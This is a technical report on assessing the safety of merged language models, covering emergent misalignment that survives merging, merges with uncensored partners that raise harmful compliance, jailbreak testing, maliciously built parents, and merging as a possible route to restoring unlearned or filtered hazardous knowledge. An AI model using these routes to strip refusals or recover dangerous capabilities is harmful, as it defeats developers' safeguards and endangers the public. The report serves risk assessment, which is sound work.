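In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged two versions of Qwen3-4B, an Instruct version that answers directly and a Thinking version that reasons first. The table's mathematics columns show results on AIME 2025, a US high-school contest, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Thinking model's share | Average success in mathematics | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Mathematics answers with the closing marker | Instructions followed |
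|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 76.7% | 0% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 86.7% | 0% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 93.3% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 86.6% |

In this pair, the marker appears between mixing weights of 0.4 and 0.6. In a 30-billion-parameter version of the same pair, it was absent from the mathematics answers at 0.5, present in 48% of them at 0.6, and present in all of them at 0.8. For a pair of Llama models, the change happened between 0.4 and 0.8. An assessor therefore can't assume that the switch happens at the same weight in different pairs.

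The third column matters more than the second if an attacker can retry a task and recognise success. At a share of 0.4, the merge's average success was 25 points below the Thinking model's, but it solved just as many problems when given 64 attempts, which an assessor who reported only the average would miss.

Instruction-following fell well below both parents near the middle of the range and then recovered. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to instructions that limit the length of an answer, because these merges write long answers. In one answer they print, the merge at a share of 0.4 reasoned through the question at length, wrote a tool-call marker where the closing marker should have been, and then answered. So a missing closing marker doesn't mean the model isn't reasoning, and grading software that relies on that marker could record a correct answer as a failure. If that happened on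 a dangerous task, a small change to the prompt or the software might recover the ability.

The difficulty of the questions can also move the switch. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) evenly merged two 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. The closing marker appeared in 71% of answers to school mathematics problems, 13% of answers to harder competition problems and none of the answers to AIME problems. An assessor who located the switch using easy, harmless questions could therefore misplace it for a difficult, dangerous task.

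### One rule name, opposite results

Wu et al. and Yang et al. both merged the two Qwen3-4B models and tested the results on AIME 2025. The two groups' equal-weight averages behaved similarly, but their task-arithmetic and TIES merges did not.

| Merge rule | Success, Wu and colleagues | Closing marker, Wu and colleagues | Success, Yang and colleagues | Closing marker, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
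| Even average | 62.5% | 59.6% | 65.8% | 54% |
| Task arithmetic | 61.7% | 0.5% | 73.3% | 98% |
| TIES | 61.5% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0% |

Since the even averages agree, differences in testing probably don't explain the reversal. The settings used with each merge rule are a more likely cause, and Wu and colleagues show that one setting can have a large effect. They calculated the task vectors for the table by subtracting an earlier Qwen3-4B chat model from each parent. When they subtracted the pretrained base model instead, success under task arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 69.6%, the share of answers with the marker rose from 0.5% to 43.0%, and the share of instructions followed rose from 39.0% to 76.3%.

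Merged models with similar scores can also behave differently. In the same study, the even average and the SLERP, DARE, TIES and first task-arithmetic merges had success rates between 61.4% and 62.6% in mathematics, but the marker appeared in 0.5% to 65.4% of answers. An assessor who compared only the mathematics scores might have treated the merge rules as interchangeable.

Some rules barely move the merge away from the base model. Model Stock, one of the rules that Hitit and colleagues tested, averages the N parents and then keeps only a fraction t of the average change from the base:

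t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

Here θ is the average angle between the parents' changes. For two parents with cos θ = 0.05, t is 0.1/1.05, or about 10%, so the merge is mostly the base model. Hitit and colleagues found that Model Stock merges scored much like the base, as did their TIES merges, in which they had scaled the parents' changes down to a tenth. If either kind of merge tested as harmless, that would be weak evidence that a merge adding the parents' changes at full size is harmless too.

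Abrupt changes also occur with merge rules other than plain averaging. *M2A* (2026) reports tests at a range of mixing weights for merges that combine mathematical reasoning with an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps. Under task arithmetic, SLERP, TIES and DARE, the reasoning often stayed about as short as the original agent's and then jumped to nearly the test's length limit. A merged model just past such a jump may fail because the test cuts it off, so an assessor should raise the limit before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

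### Emergent misalignment and the choice of partner

The same questions arise for harmful tendencies such as emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model typically still refused openly harmful requests, so the effect differs from a loss of safeguard behaviour.

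Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters with this fault, made for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and another trained on risky financial advice. They merged these two with each other, and the medical adapter with a benign one. Before merging, they rescaled the partner so that the overall size of its weight changes matched that of the adapter it joined. In the table, the mixing weight is the partner's share, and the figures are the percentage of broad misalignment retained.

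| Model and partner | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, partner shares the misalignment | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, partner shares the misalignment | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When the partner shared the misalignment, merged models retained between 83% and 96% of the misalignment rate predicted by interpolating between the two parents, at every mixing weight tested. When the partner was benign, retention was measured against the original adapter's rate. The Qwen merge with 40% of the benign partner retained only 10% of that rate, but it would have retained 60% if misalignment faded in proportion to the adapter's share.

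Interpolation overestimated the misalignment in all of these merges, which is the safer direction for an error. An assessor still shouldn't assume that merging with a benign model will remove a dangerous ability, because parents that share a base model also share whatever hazardous knowledge it had, unless fine-tuning removed it. For that knowledge, the merge in which both parents shared the misalignment is probably the closer comparison.

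The rescaling also matters when applying these figures to ordinary merges, which are usually done without it. If one parent's task vector is ten times as long as the other's, a 10% share of it contributes slightly more than a 90% share of the other. When Zhou and Rodolà skipped the rescaling, even a 10% share of one benign adapter, trained for retrieval, removed the misalignment entirely. An assessor should therefore record the size of each task vector along with its mixing weight.

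### The narrow harm lasts longer

The medical adapter gave bad medical advice, as it was trained to, and also became broadly misaligned. Zhou and Rodolà tested both behaviours with matching sets of eight questions. For example, a general question about being bored became one about being bored in a hospital.

The broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm as the benign partner's share of the merge increased. When that share was 0.4 in the Qwen merge, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the narrow harm. Across both harmful adapters, both models and seven mixing weights, the merge retained significantly more of the narrow harm in 22 of 28 settings and significantly more of the broad misalignment in none. In most of the other six settings, either little had faded yet or almost nothing was left.

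The gap varied between adapters. With random weight changes mixed in at a share of 0.25, the Qwen financial adapter retained 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow harm, while the medical adapter retained 38% and 67%. A result for one harmful parent therefore does not reliably predict how quickly another's behaviour will fade.

So a merged model can pass a general test for misalignment and still give dangerous advice in the area where a parent was trained to give it. Something similar could happen with a parent fine-tuned to write malicious software, but that would depend on the merged model's ability as well as its tendencies, and the experiment tested only what the models tended to say.

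### Comparing merge rules by retention

Zhou and Rodolà also changed the merge rule while keeping the adapters fixed. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment, and then how much of the narrow harm, was retained at a mixing weight of 0.2.

| Merge rule | Qwen: broad / narrow | Llama: broad / narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% / 70% | 44% / 69% |
| DARE | 56% / 76% | 43% / 69% |
| Magnitude pruning (keeps only the largest changes) | 40% / 70% | 37% / 61% |
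| DARE with TIES | 39% / 59% | 33% / 49% |
| TIES | 26% / 50% | 14% / 36% |

Linear merging and DARE retained the most of both behaviours, and TIES retained the least. The order was broadly similar at the other mixing weights up to 0.4. At 0.5, almost nothing of either behaviour remained under any rule. An assessor who tested only a TIES merge of these adapters would have underestimated both behaviours in a linear merge.

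Trimming small changes is unlikely to explain most of the loss of harmful behaviour under TIES. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's changes, without merging it with a partner, the adapter retained 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm. Keeping a random quarter instead eliminated both. The sign election in TIES is a more likely cause, because it lets a benign partner's larger changes replace harmful ones. DARE also deletes changes at random, but it compensates by rescaling those that remain.

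Small differences in the table may be noise. The comparison of merge rules used 480 answers for each setting, compared with about 1,400 in the main sweep. At a mixing weight of 0.25, what appears to be the same linear Qwen merge retained 36% of its broad misalignment in the rule comparison and 51% in the main sweep. The gap between linear merging and TIES is less likely to be noise because it appears on both models.

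All these figures also depend on a language model's labelling of each answer as harmful or not. A second model from another developer gave similar labels (kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One person checked 62 answers and agreed with the first model's labels on 90% of them. These checks support the scoring, but each set had only eight questions.

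Zhou and Rodolà also merged only adapters, which leave some parts of a model unchanged, so the ranking of rules may not hold for merges of full sets of weights, such as those by Klagges and colleagues. The ranking also doesn't hold for every ability, since DARE with TIES did far better than TIES alone in Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics experiment.

### Running a sweep

An assessor could start by testing the two parents and nine merges, with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and repeat this for each merge rule and group of settings that the prediction covers. For each model, the assessor should record its average score, its success over repeated attempts, the length of its answers and whether it reasons or uses tools.

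The next merges should go where neighbouring results differ by more than chance would explain. If two models each give 200 answers and succeed about 50% of the time, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be noise.

Scores alone can miss a change in behaviour. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to find such changes by measuring the statistical distance between the outputs a model produces at neighbouring settings. It varied the sampling temperature, a number in the prompt and the amount of training rather than a mixing weight, but the calculation would be the same. One simple measure is the total variation distance:

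distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p and q are the shares of each kind of answer at two neighbouring mixing weights. Suppose one merge answers 50% of questions correctly without visible reasoning and gets the other 50% wrong. The next merge answers 20% correctly without visible reasoning and 30% correctly with it, and gets 50% wrong. Both score 50%, but the distance between them is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the assessor should build more merges at mixing weights between these two.

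When behaviour changes between two tested weights, the assessor can locate the change by testing the midpoint and repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Seven more merges reduce an interval of 0.1 to less than 0.001, which would be enough to locate a switch like the one at 0.504. This works when behaviour changes in a single step. It can miss a narrow peak between two merges that behave alike, so the assessor should also test a few extra weights where behaviour appears constant.

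At every mixing weight, the assessor should test the narrow harm directly. Suppose a parent gives harmful answers to 30% of both general and medical questions, and a merge retains 10% of the general tendency and 37% of the medical one. The merge will give harmful answers to about 3% of general questions and 11% of medical ones. If the assessor asks eight general questions once each, there is a 78% chance that every answer will look harmless. With eight medical questions the chance is still 39%, so the assessor should sample many answers to each question. If a parent's fine-tuning data is secret, the assessor may not know which narrow harm to test for, and should try several specialised areas before relying on harmless answers to general questions.

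## Assessing hazardous knowledge and refusals separately

A merged model can be more dangerous than its parents even if it has no knowledge that they lack. To get harmful help, a user needs a model that has the relevant knowledge, doesn't refuse the request and gives a usable explanation. Merging can change each of these by a different amount, so an assessor should forecast hazardous knowledge, safeguard behaviour and instruction-following separately.

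In the made-up example below, a base model and its chat version have the knowledge to answer the same share of dangerous questions. The base model rarely refuses, but its answers ramble. The chat model nearly always refuses, though it explains things well when it does answer.

| | Knows the answer | Agrees to give it | Explains it usably | Gives usable help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 95% | 10% | 6% |
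| Chat model | 60% | 5% | 90% | 3% |
| Merge | 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |

The last column is the product of the other three, which assumes they are independent. The merged model gives usable help about six times as often as the base model, although its knowledge is unchanged and its other two scores lie between its parents'. A knowledge test such as WMDP would show no difference between the three models.

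### A sweep from base model to chat model

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and of Qwen2.5-7B. They mainly wanted to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. As a safety check, they also ran WMDP and ToxiGen, a test for hateful language, on nine merges of each pair. The table shows some of the results alongside scores from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. The IFEval scores are for merges made with SLERP, the merging rule they used most. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

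| Instruction-tuned share | Gemma: WMDP | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: IFEval | Qwen: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 56.2% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 43.3% | 47.5% | 62.1% | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| 0.7 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 58.3% | 58.2% | 76.2% | 62.1% | 58.1% | 56.8% |
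| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 56.4% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 71.4% |

Hazardous knowledge scores hardly changed across the merges, staying between 57% and 59% for Gemma and between about 60% and 62% for Qwen, but ToxiGen scores fell steeply as soon as any of the base model was mixed in. For the Gemma merge with a 10% base share, interpolating between the parents' scores would have predicted 82% on ToxiGen, but the merge scored 58%. It still followed instructions almost as well as the instruction-tuned parent did.

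ToxiGen is a loose proxy for safeguard behaviour, because it doesn't test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon. The Gemma base model and the three merges closest to it also scored exactly 43.2% each, which could mean they gave the same answer to every question. The sweep is therefore better evidence about hazardous knowledge than about refusals.

It also tests the best-parent claim on WMDP, a proxy for dangerous capability, and the claim fails. All nine Gemma merges beat both parents, by up to 2.4 points, as did six of the nine Qwen merges, by up to 1.7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so luck may explain part of any one gain, and the merges are too similar to count as independent evidence. But Hu and colleagues found comparable gains on ordinary knowledge tests, so luck is less likely to explain all of them.

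Interpolation underestimated the WMDP scores by at most 3.5 points, so a margin of 5 points would have covered every merge in the sweep. That is reassuring for merges between a base model and its chat version, where nearly all of the knowledge comes from the base. It gives little evidence about merges between two specialists with different knowledge.

### Whether a public base model sets a safety floor

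Hu and colleagues argue that merging a base model with its instruction-tuned version adds no new risk. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" because anyone can already download it, and they conclude that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model alone.

Their measurements don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and 15 of the 18 merges scored above the base on WMDP. These differences are small, but the argument has a more serious problem: it leaves out usability. The Gemma base model followed 19% of instructions, while the merge with a 10% base share followed 76%. On hard competition mathematics, they scored 16% and 55%. The argument holds only if a malicious user could get as much help from the base model as from the merge.

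That assumption is reasonable for an expert, who could recover much of what instruction tuning provides by writing worked examples into a prompt or fine-tuning the base model on ordinary conversations. A novice who just types in a question would get far more from the merge than from the base model.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the instruction-tuned model is public too, and anyone who knows how to merge models could make the merge on a laptop, so publishing it gives them almost nothing. But this argument relies on comparing the merge with everything people can build from public models, not with the base model alone. It also doesn't apply to a company that offers the merge through an app, because most of its users would never download or merge a model. For them, the relevant comparison is with the safer chat model that the merge replaces.

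Neither argument extends easily to merges of two specialists, because either specialist may have knowledge that the base model never had. A merge such as the earlier example, which combined a virology expert with an uncensored storyteller, could therefore be more dangerous than the base model or either parent. An assessor should compare such a merge with its two parents used together.

### Merging a specialist with a safer model

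In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested merges in which one parent had better safeguards and the other had more specialist knowledge. One merge combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label the answers safe or unsafe. They measured biology knowledge with medical exam questions and biology-related subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

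| Model | Safe answers | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES merge, settings tuned by hand | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| SLERP merge, settings tuned by hand | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES merge, search for biology skill only | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES merge, search for biology skill and refusals | 96.0% | 73.6% |

Every merge of this pair showed more knowledge of biology than either parent. The hand-tuned TIES merge gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the prompts, about five times as often as Llama. Even so, the subtitle overstates what happened with this pair, because every merge gave safe answers more often than the parents' average of 73.1%.

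Other combinations did worse. Hammoud and colleagues merged a Mistral chat model (91.5% safe answers) with a science and engineering model (64.8%). When their search optimized only for scientific skill, the resulting TIES merge scored 61.6%. Adding a mathematics model as a third parent lowered the score to 49.1%, although the least safe of the three parents scored 65.0%. So an assessor can't assume that a merge will be at least as safe as its least safe parent.

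Their remedy was to treat refusing as another skill to preserve. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected refusals from the parents, and then searched for mixing weights that reproduced both the refusals and the specialists' correct answers. This raised the three-parent TIES merge's share of safe answers from 49.1% to 76.6% and slightly improved its scores on the science and common-sense tests. The method needs at least one parent that refuses reliably. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because they used Llama Guard 2 both to select the refusals for the search and to grade the final answers.

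The comparison between the last two rows of the table matters most for a forecast. The two merges use the same parents and merge rule, and their biology accuracy differs by only 0.4 points, but one gives unsafe answers five times as often as the other. The assessor needs to know what the person making the merge was optimising for, and can't learn this from the parents' scores.

### Refusing plain requests and refusing under pressure

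In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more systematic experiment. They built 120 merges by combining three chat models with two kinds of partner, using four merge rules and five mixing weights. One partner was a harmless mathematics adapter, and the other was an uncensored version of the same chat model, with its tendency to refuse removed. The researchers gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed.

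Adding 60% of the uncensored partner's task vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 20% to 46%, while its MMLU score stayed at 74% and its school mathematics score at 80%. Adding the whole vector raised compliance to 61%. This is the clearest evidence that a merged model can comply with many more harmful requests while its measured knowledge stays the same.

The effect of the harmless partner depended on the chat model. On Mistral, which already complied with 48% of the requests, merging in either partner raised compliance to between 51% and 65%. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent safety improvement from the mathematics adapter on Qwen and Llama to how the classifiers scored requests involving copyright. The choice of merge rule made little difference, as the results for all four rules were within 3.5 points of each other. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, faded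 much faster under TIES than under linear merging, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a ranking of merge rules for one kind of harmful behaviour applies to another.

A model's refusal of plain requests is also weak evidence that it will refuse a determined user. Ma and colleagues repeated some of the tests with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round refusals. Qwen and Llama merges had looked similarly safe on plain requests, but the Qwen merges complied with 66% to 76% of the jailbreak prompts and the Llama merges with 22% to 24%. A Gemma-2-9B merge complied with 2% of plain requests but 60% of jailbreak prompts. Gemma complied with 64% of the jailbreak prompts before merging, so that weakness came from the parent. Assessors should therefore test the parents with jailbreak prompts too, or they may attribute an inherited weakness to merging or miss it entirely.

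A parent can weaken refusals even when a check of its weights doesn't flag it. Ma and colleagues compared each chat model with its uncensored version to find the directions in which the weights had moved, then measured how much of a task vector lay along those directions. The share was 99% for the uncensored partner, partly because the directions were derived from that model, and about 0.1% for mathematics and coding adapters. But a model uncensored by a different kind of fine-tuning also scored 0.1%, and merging it into Qwen raised harmful compliance from 20% to 47%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that parents built with hostile intent can also pass individual safety checks and still produce an unsafe merge.

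### Restoring refusals by merging

Merging can also repair safeguards. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, and several methods merge the fine-tuned model with a safer one to bring them back. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, do this only in the layers where fine-tuning seems to have caused damage:

1. Fine-tune a second copy of the chat model on harmful requests paired with safe replies. Call its change in a given layer S.
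2. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's weights. The result, V, represents what safety training changed.
3. Project the task fine-tune's change, F, onto V, and calculate the cosine of the angle between F and its projection. A value near 1 means that F agrees with the safety changes.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold, typically 0.6 to 0.8, replace F with αF + (1 − α)S. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

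The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on school mathematics.

| Measure | Original | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| School mathematics | 73.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Instructions followed | 78.3% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

Harmful answers more than doubled and then fell below their original level, while general knowledge changed by less than half a point. Djuhera and colleagues found the same pattern on three other models. The repair restored the model's refusals without removing the knowledge the damaged model had. If the repaired model's weights are public, another merge could weaken the refusals again, so an assessor of an open-weight merge shouldn't lower the knowledge forecast just because the merge refuses harmful requests.

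Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used a simpler method, averaging each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from and choosing the mixing weight by performance on the new task. Across three model families and four harmless tasks, this often brought compliance with harmful requests back near the chat model's level while keeping the new skill. But they tested only plain harmful requests, so the restored refusals might fail against adversarial prompts.

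Restoring a merged model's refusals sometimes reduces its skill as well. With the method in *LED-Merging* (2025), a merge of a safe Llama 3 model and a coding specialist complied with 14.75% of harmful requests, compared with 61.25% for the specialist and 21.5% for the original Llama 3 model. But a merge with a mathematics specialist solved only 52% of school mathematics problems, down from the specialist's 79%. An assessor who sees harmful answers fall should check whether the merge has become safer or just less competent.

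Farn and colleagues also found that averaging restored much of Llama 3's ability to follow instructions, which fine-tuning on reasoning and medical conversations had damaged. Crisostomi describes this kind of repair as a common use of merging, with examples from robotics and the analysis of animal sounds. Merging could therefore make a model more dangerous without increasing its knowledge. For example, a model with heavy additional training in biology might score well on WMDP but fail hands-on tasks because it no longer follows instructions properly. Merging it with a chat model could fix that. The merge might also restore refusals, but not if the chat model is uncensored.

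An assessor should therefore also give the specialist and the merge harmless hands-on tasks. A large improvement on those tasks would be a warning sign even if the WMDP score hasn't changed.

### When refusals survive and recognition doesn't

Merging can affect some safeguards more than others. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a very small chat model. They trained one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. They then merged the two in equal shares.

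| Model | Harm level correct | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classification parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

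Interpolation would have forecast 39% for classification and 44% for refusals. In the same merges, one forecast was far too high and the other far too low, so an assessor couldn't correct both by adding a single margin.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the size of the task vectors. The refusal parent was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classification parent on about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal parent's changes were four to five times as large as the classification parent's. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they weren't cancelling each other out. TIES favours larger changes, and when the parents' changes had opposite signs, it chose the refusal parent's sign 73.5% of the time.

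To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Refusals fell to 59% in the linear and SLERP merges and 69% in the TIES merge, but classification stayed at or below 10.5% in all three. Only the DARE-TIES merge recovered on classification, reaching 20.0%, while its refusals fell to 29.2%. Size therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. The retrained parent's refusal rate was also lower before merging, at 77%, so the experiment didn't change size alone.

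The word "collapse" may also overstate what the merges lost. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, yet every merge scored below that and two scored below 1%. Refusals or wrongly formatted answers could produce such low scores even if the merges could still tell the levels apart. Comparing the probabilities the merges assign to the four labels would help show whether they can.

The refusals survived here when they came from the parent with the much larger task vector, so this result doesn't mean that refusals are generally more likely to survive merging. A specialist with long additional training in biology might have a larger task vector than the parent that supplies the refusals, and the refusals could then disappear instead. Nobody has tested that case directly, but an assessor can easily calculate the sizes of the task vectors before merging and get some warning.

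### Merging hazardous knowledge back into a model that lacks it

Some developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of an open-weight model. They can remove it after training, which is called unlearning, or filter it out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These safeguards are more ambitious than refusals because they should leave little hazardous knowledge for a user to extract. But a user might be able to restore that knowledge by merging the model with a closely related one that still has it.

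No published experiment appears to have tested whether a merged language model keeps hazardous knowledge that only one parent has. The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Fuse to Forget* (2023), researchers trained models to use different shortcuts (misleading cues that happened to predict the right answer in the training data). When they averaged two such models equally, the merged model kept the ability both parents shared but largely lost each parent's own shortcut. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image models. This pattern suggests that hazardous knowledge held by only one parent would tend to fade. But it does not always hold, because Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge kept skills that were concentrated in one parent or another.

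The closest analogue is an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) describes merging a version that had forgotten ships with one that had forgotten aeroplanes. Each parent could still recognise what the other had forgotten, yet the merged model had forgotten both. When a third parent that had forgotten cats was added, the merged model had forgotten all three. This result may not extend to hazardous knowledge, because recognising a ship is much simpler than knowing a laboratory procedure, and because the parents had all been through the same kind of unlearning.

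Experiments on language models have mostly merged parents that had both unlearned the same material. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025), unlearning stayed about equally effective at every mixing weight between two such models. The system in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged two complementary unlearned models to balance forgetting against keeping useful knowledge. Neither result shows what happens when one parent still has the knowledge.

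Merging might also affect filtered and unlearned models differently. Unlearning changes a model's weights to suppress knowledge, and merging could pass those changes on, as it seems to have done in CLIP. A filtered model has no such changes, so the merged model might get the knowledge from its other parent. But two models pretrained separately on different data may not be compatible enough to merge.

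A newer training technique would provide a cleaner pair of models for testing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how developers can concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights during training and delete those weights before release. The models before and after deletion are identical except for those weights, and only the original has the dangerous capability. Averaging the two equally would restore the deleted weights at half their size, but it is unclear how much of the capability would return.

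To find out, researchers could merge such a pair at several mixing weights and run WMDP on every model. Suppose the model without the knowledge scores 26%, about what guessing would give, and the other scores 60%. Interpolation gives a forecast of 43% for an even merge. A score near 60% would mean that the safeguard offers almost no protection once someone can merge the model with a related one that has the knowledge, while a score near 26% would suggest that the knowledge is still missing. Until someone runs this test, an assessor should assume that a merge can score at least two or three points higher on WMDP than its higher-scoring parent, since merges have already beaten both parents by that much.

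## Choosing which merges to build and test

An assessor can test only a tiny share of the merges that a prediction covers, and how the assessor chooses them determines what can be concluded from the results. A random sample can show that dangerous merges are rare, but a deliberate search is better at finding one.

### Counting the candidates

Twenty compatible parents form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. They form 1,048,555 sets of two or more, which is all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets minus the empty set and the 20 single models.

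Each set can produce many merges. With five merge rules and nine mixing weights, the 190 pairs alone give 190 × 5 × 9 = 8,550 candidates, before counting settings such as how much TIES trims.

A new parent can join any non-empty set of the N existing ones, so it adds 2^N − 1 sets. The twenty-first parent adds 1,048,575, slightly more than all the earlier sets combined.

Testing a merged model takes much longer than building it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, needed about four minutes of graphics-card time to merge nine models with 7 billion weights each. Mencattini and colleagues tested merges of about that size on 1,000 school mathematics problems, which took 90 minutes per merge on a consumer graphics card.

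### What a random sample supports

Suppose a share p of all merges exceeds the assessor's limit. The chance that n independent random draws all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 draws, p is 0.99%. If none of the 300 exceeds the limit, the assessor can conclude that fewer than about 1% of the merges do. But more than 10,000 of the 1,048,555 sets could still exceed it, and 300 draws have only a 0.03% chance of including the worst one.

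The conclusion also applies only to the population the assessor drew from. If every set of parents is equally likely, about 96% of draws have between 6 and 14 parents, and a sample of 300 probably contains no pairs at all. The assessor would then learn almost nothing about SLERP merges, which always have two parents. It is better to draw the number of parents first, then the parents, the merge rule and the mixing weights, and to publish the probabilities used at each step.

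Because of measurement error, a merge that exceeds the limit can appear not to. If the limit is 60%, a merge whose true score is 62% will get 60 or fewer right on a 100-question test about 38% of the time. The assessor can allow for this by setting a trigger ten points below the limit and using many more questions to retest every merge that scores above the trigger.

AutoMerger, a program that Maxime Labonne ran in 2024, came close to this kind of sampling. It picked two models at random from the top 20 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, then merged them using either SLERP (probability 0.4) or DARE-TIES (probability 0.6). The blogger kosti collected the scores of 110 of these merges in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*. At those probabilities, about 44 should have been SLERP merges, but 61 were, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Some merges may never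 have reached the page that kosti took the scores from, or the probabilities may have changed over time. Either way, the calculation above wouldn't apply to these 110. An assessor should therefore record every draw, including merges that fail to build or produce nonsense.

### Covering every pair

Software engineers have a similar problem. A program with 20 on/off settings has over a million configurations, and a bug may appear in only some of them. Engineers who use combinatorial testing assume that each failure depends on only a few settings. If no bug depends on more than two, they can find every bug by testing a small set of configurations in which each pair of settings appears in all four on/off combinations.

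Eight configurations are enough to test every pair of 20 settings in all four on/off combinations. In the first configuration, every setting is off. Each setting is on in exactly four of the other seven, and no two settings are on in the same four. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four configurations out of seven. Every two settings are on together at least once, since 4 + 4 is more than 7. Each is also on without the other at least once, because their sets of four differ.

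If the settings are parents, the base model and seven merges would cover every pair, but each merge would have about eleven parents. A software bug caused by two settings usually appears regardless of the other 18, whereas the other parents in a merge can dilute or cancel a capability, much as benign partners removed broad misalignment in Zhou and Rodolà's merges. Building the 190 pairs separately is therefore safer.

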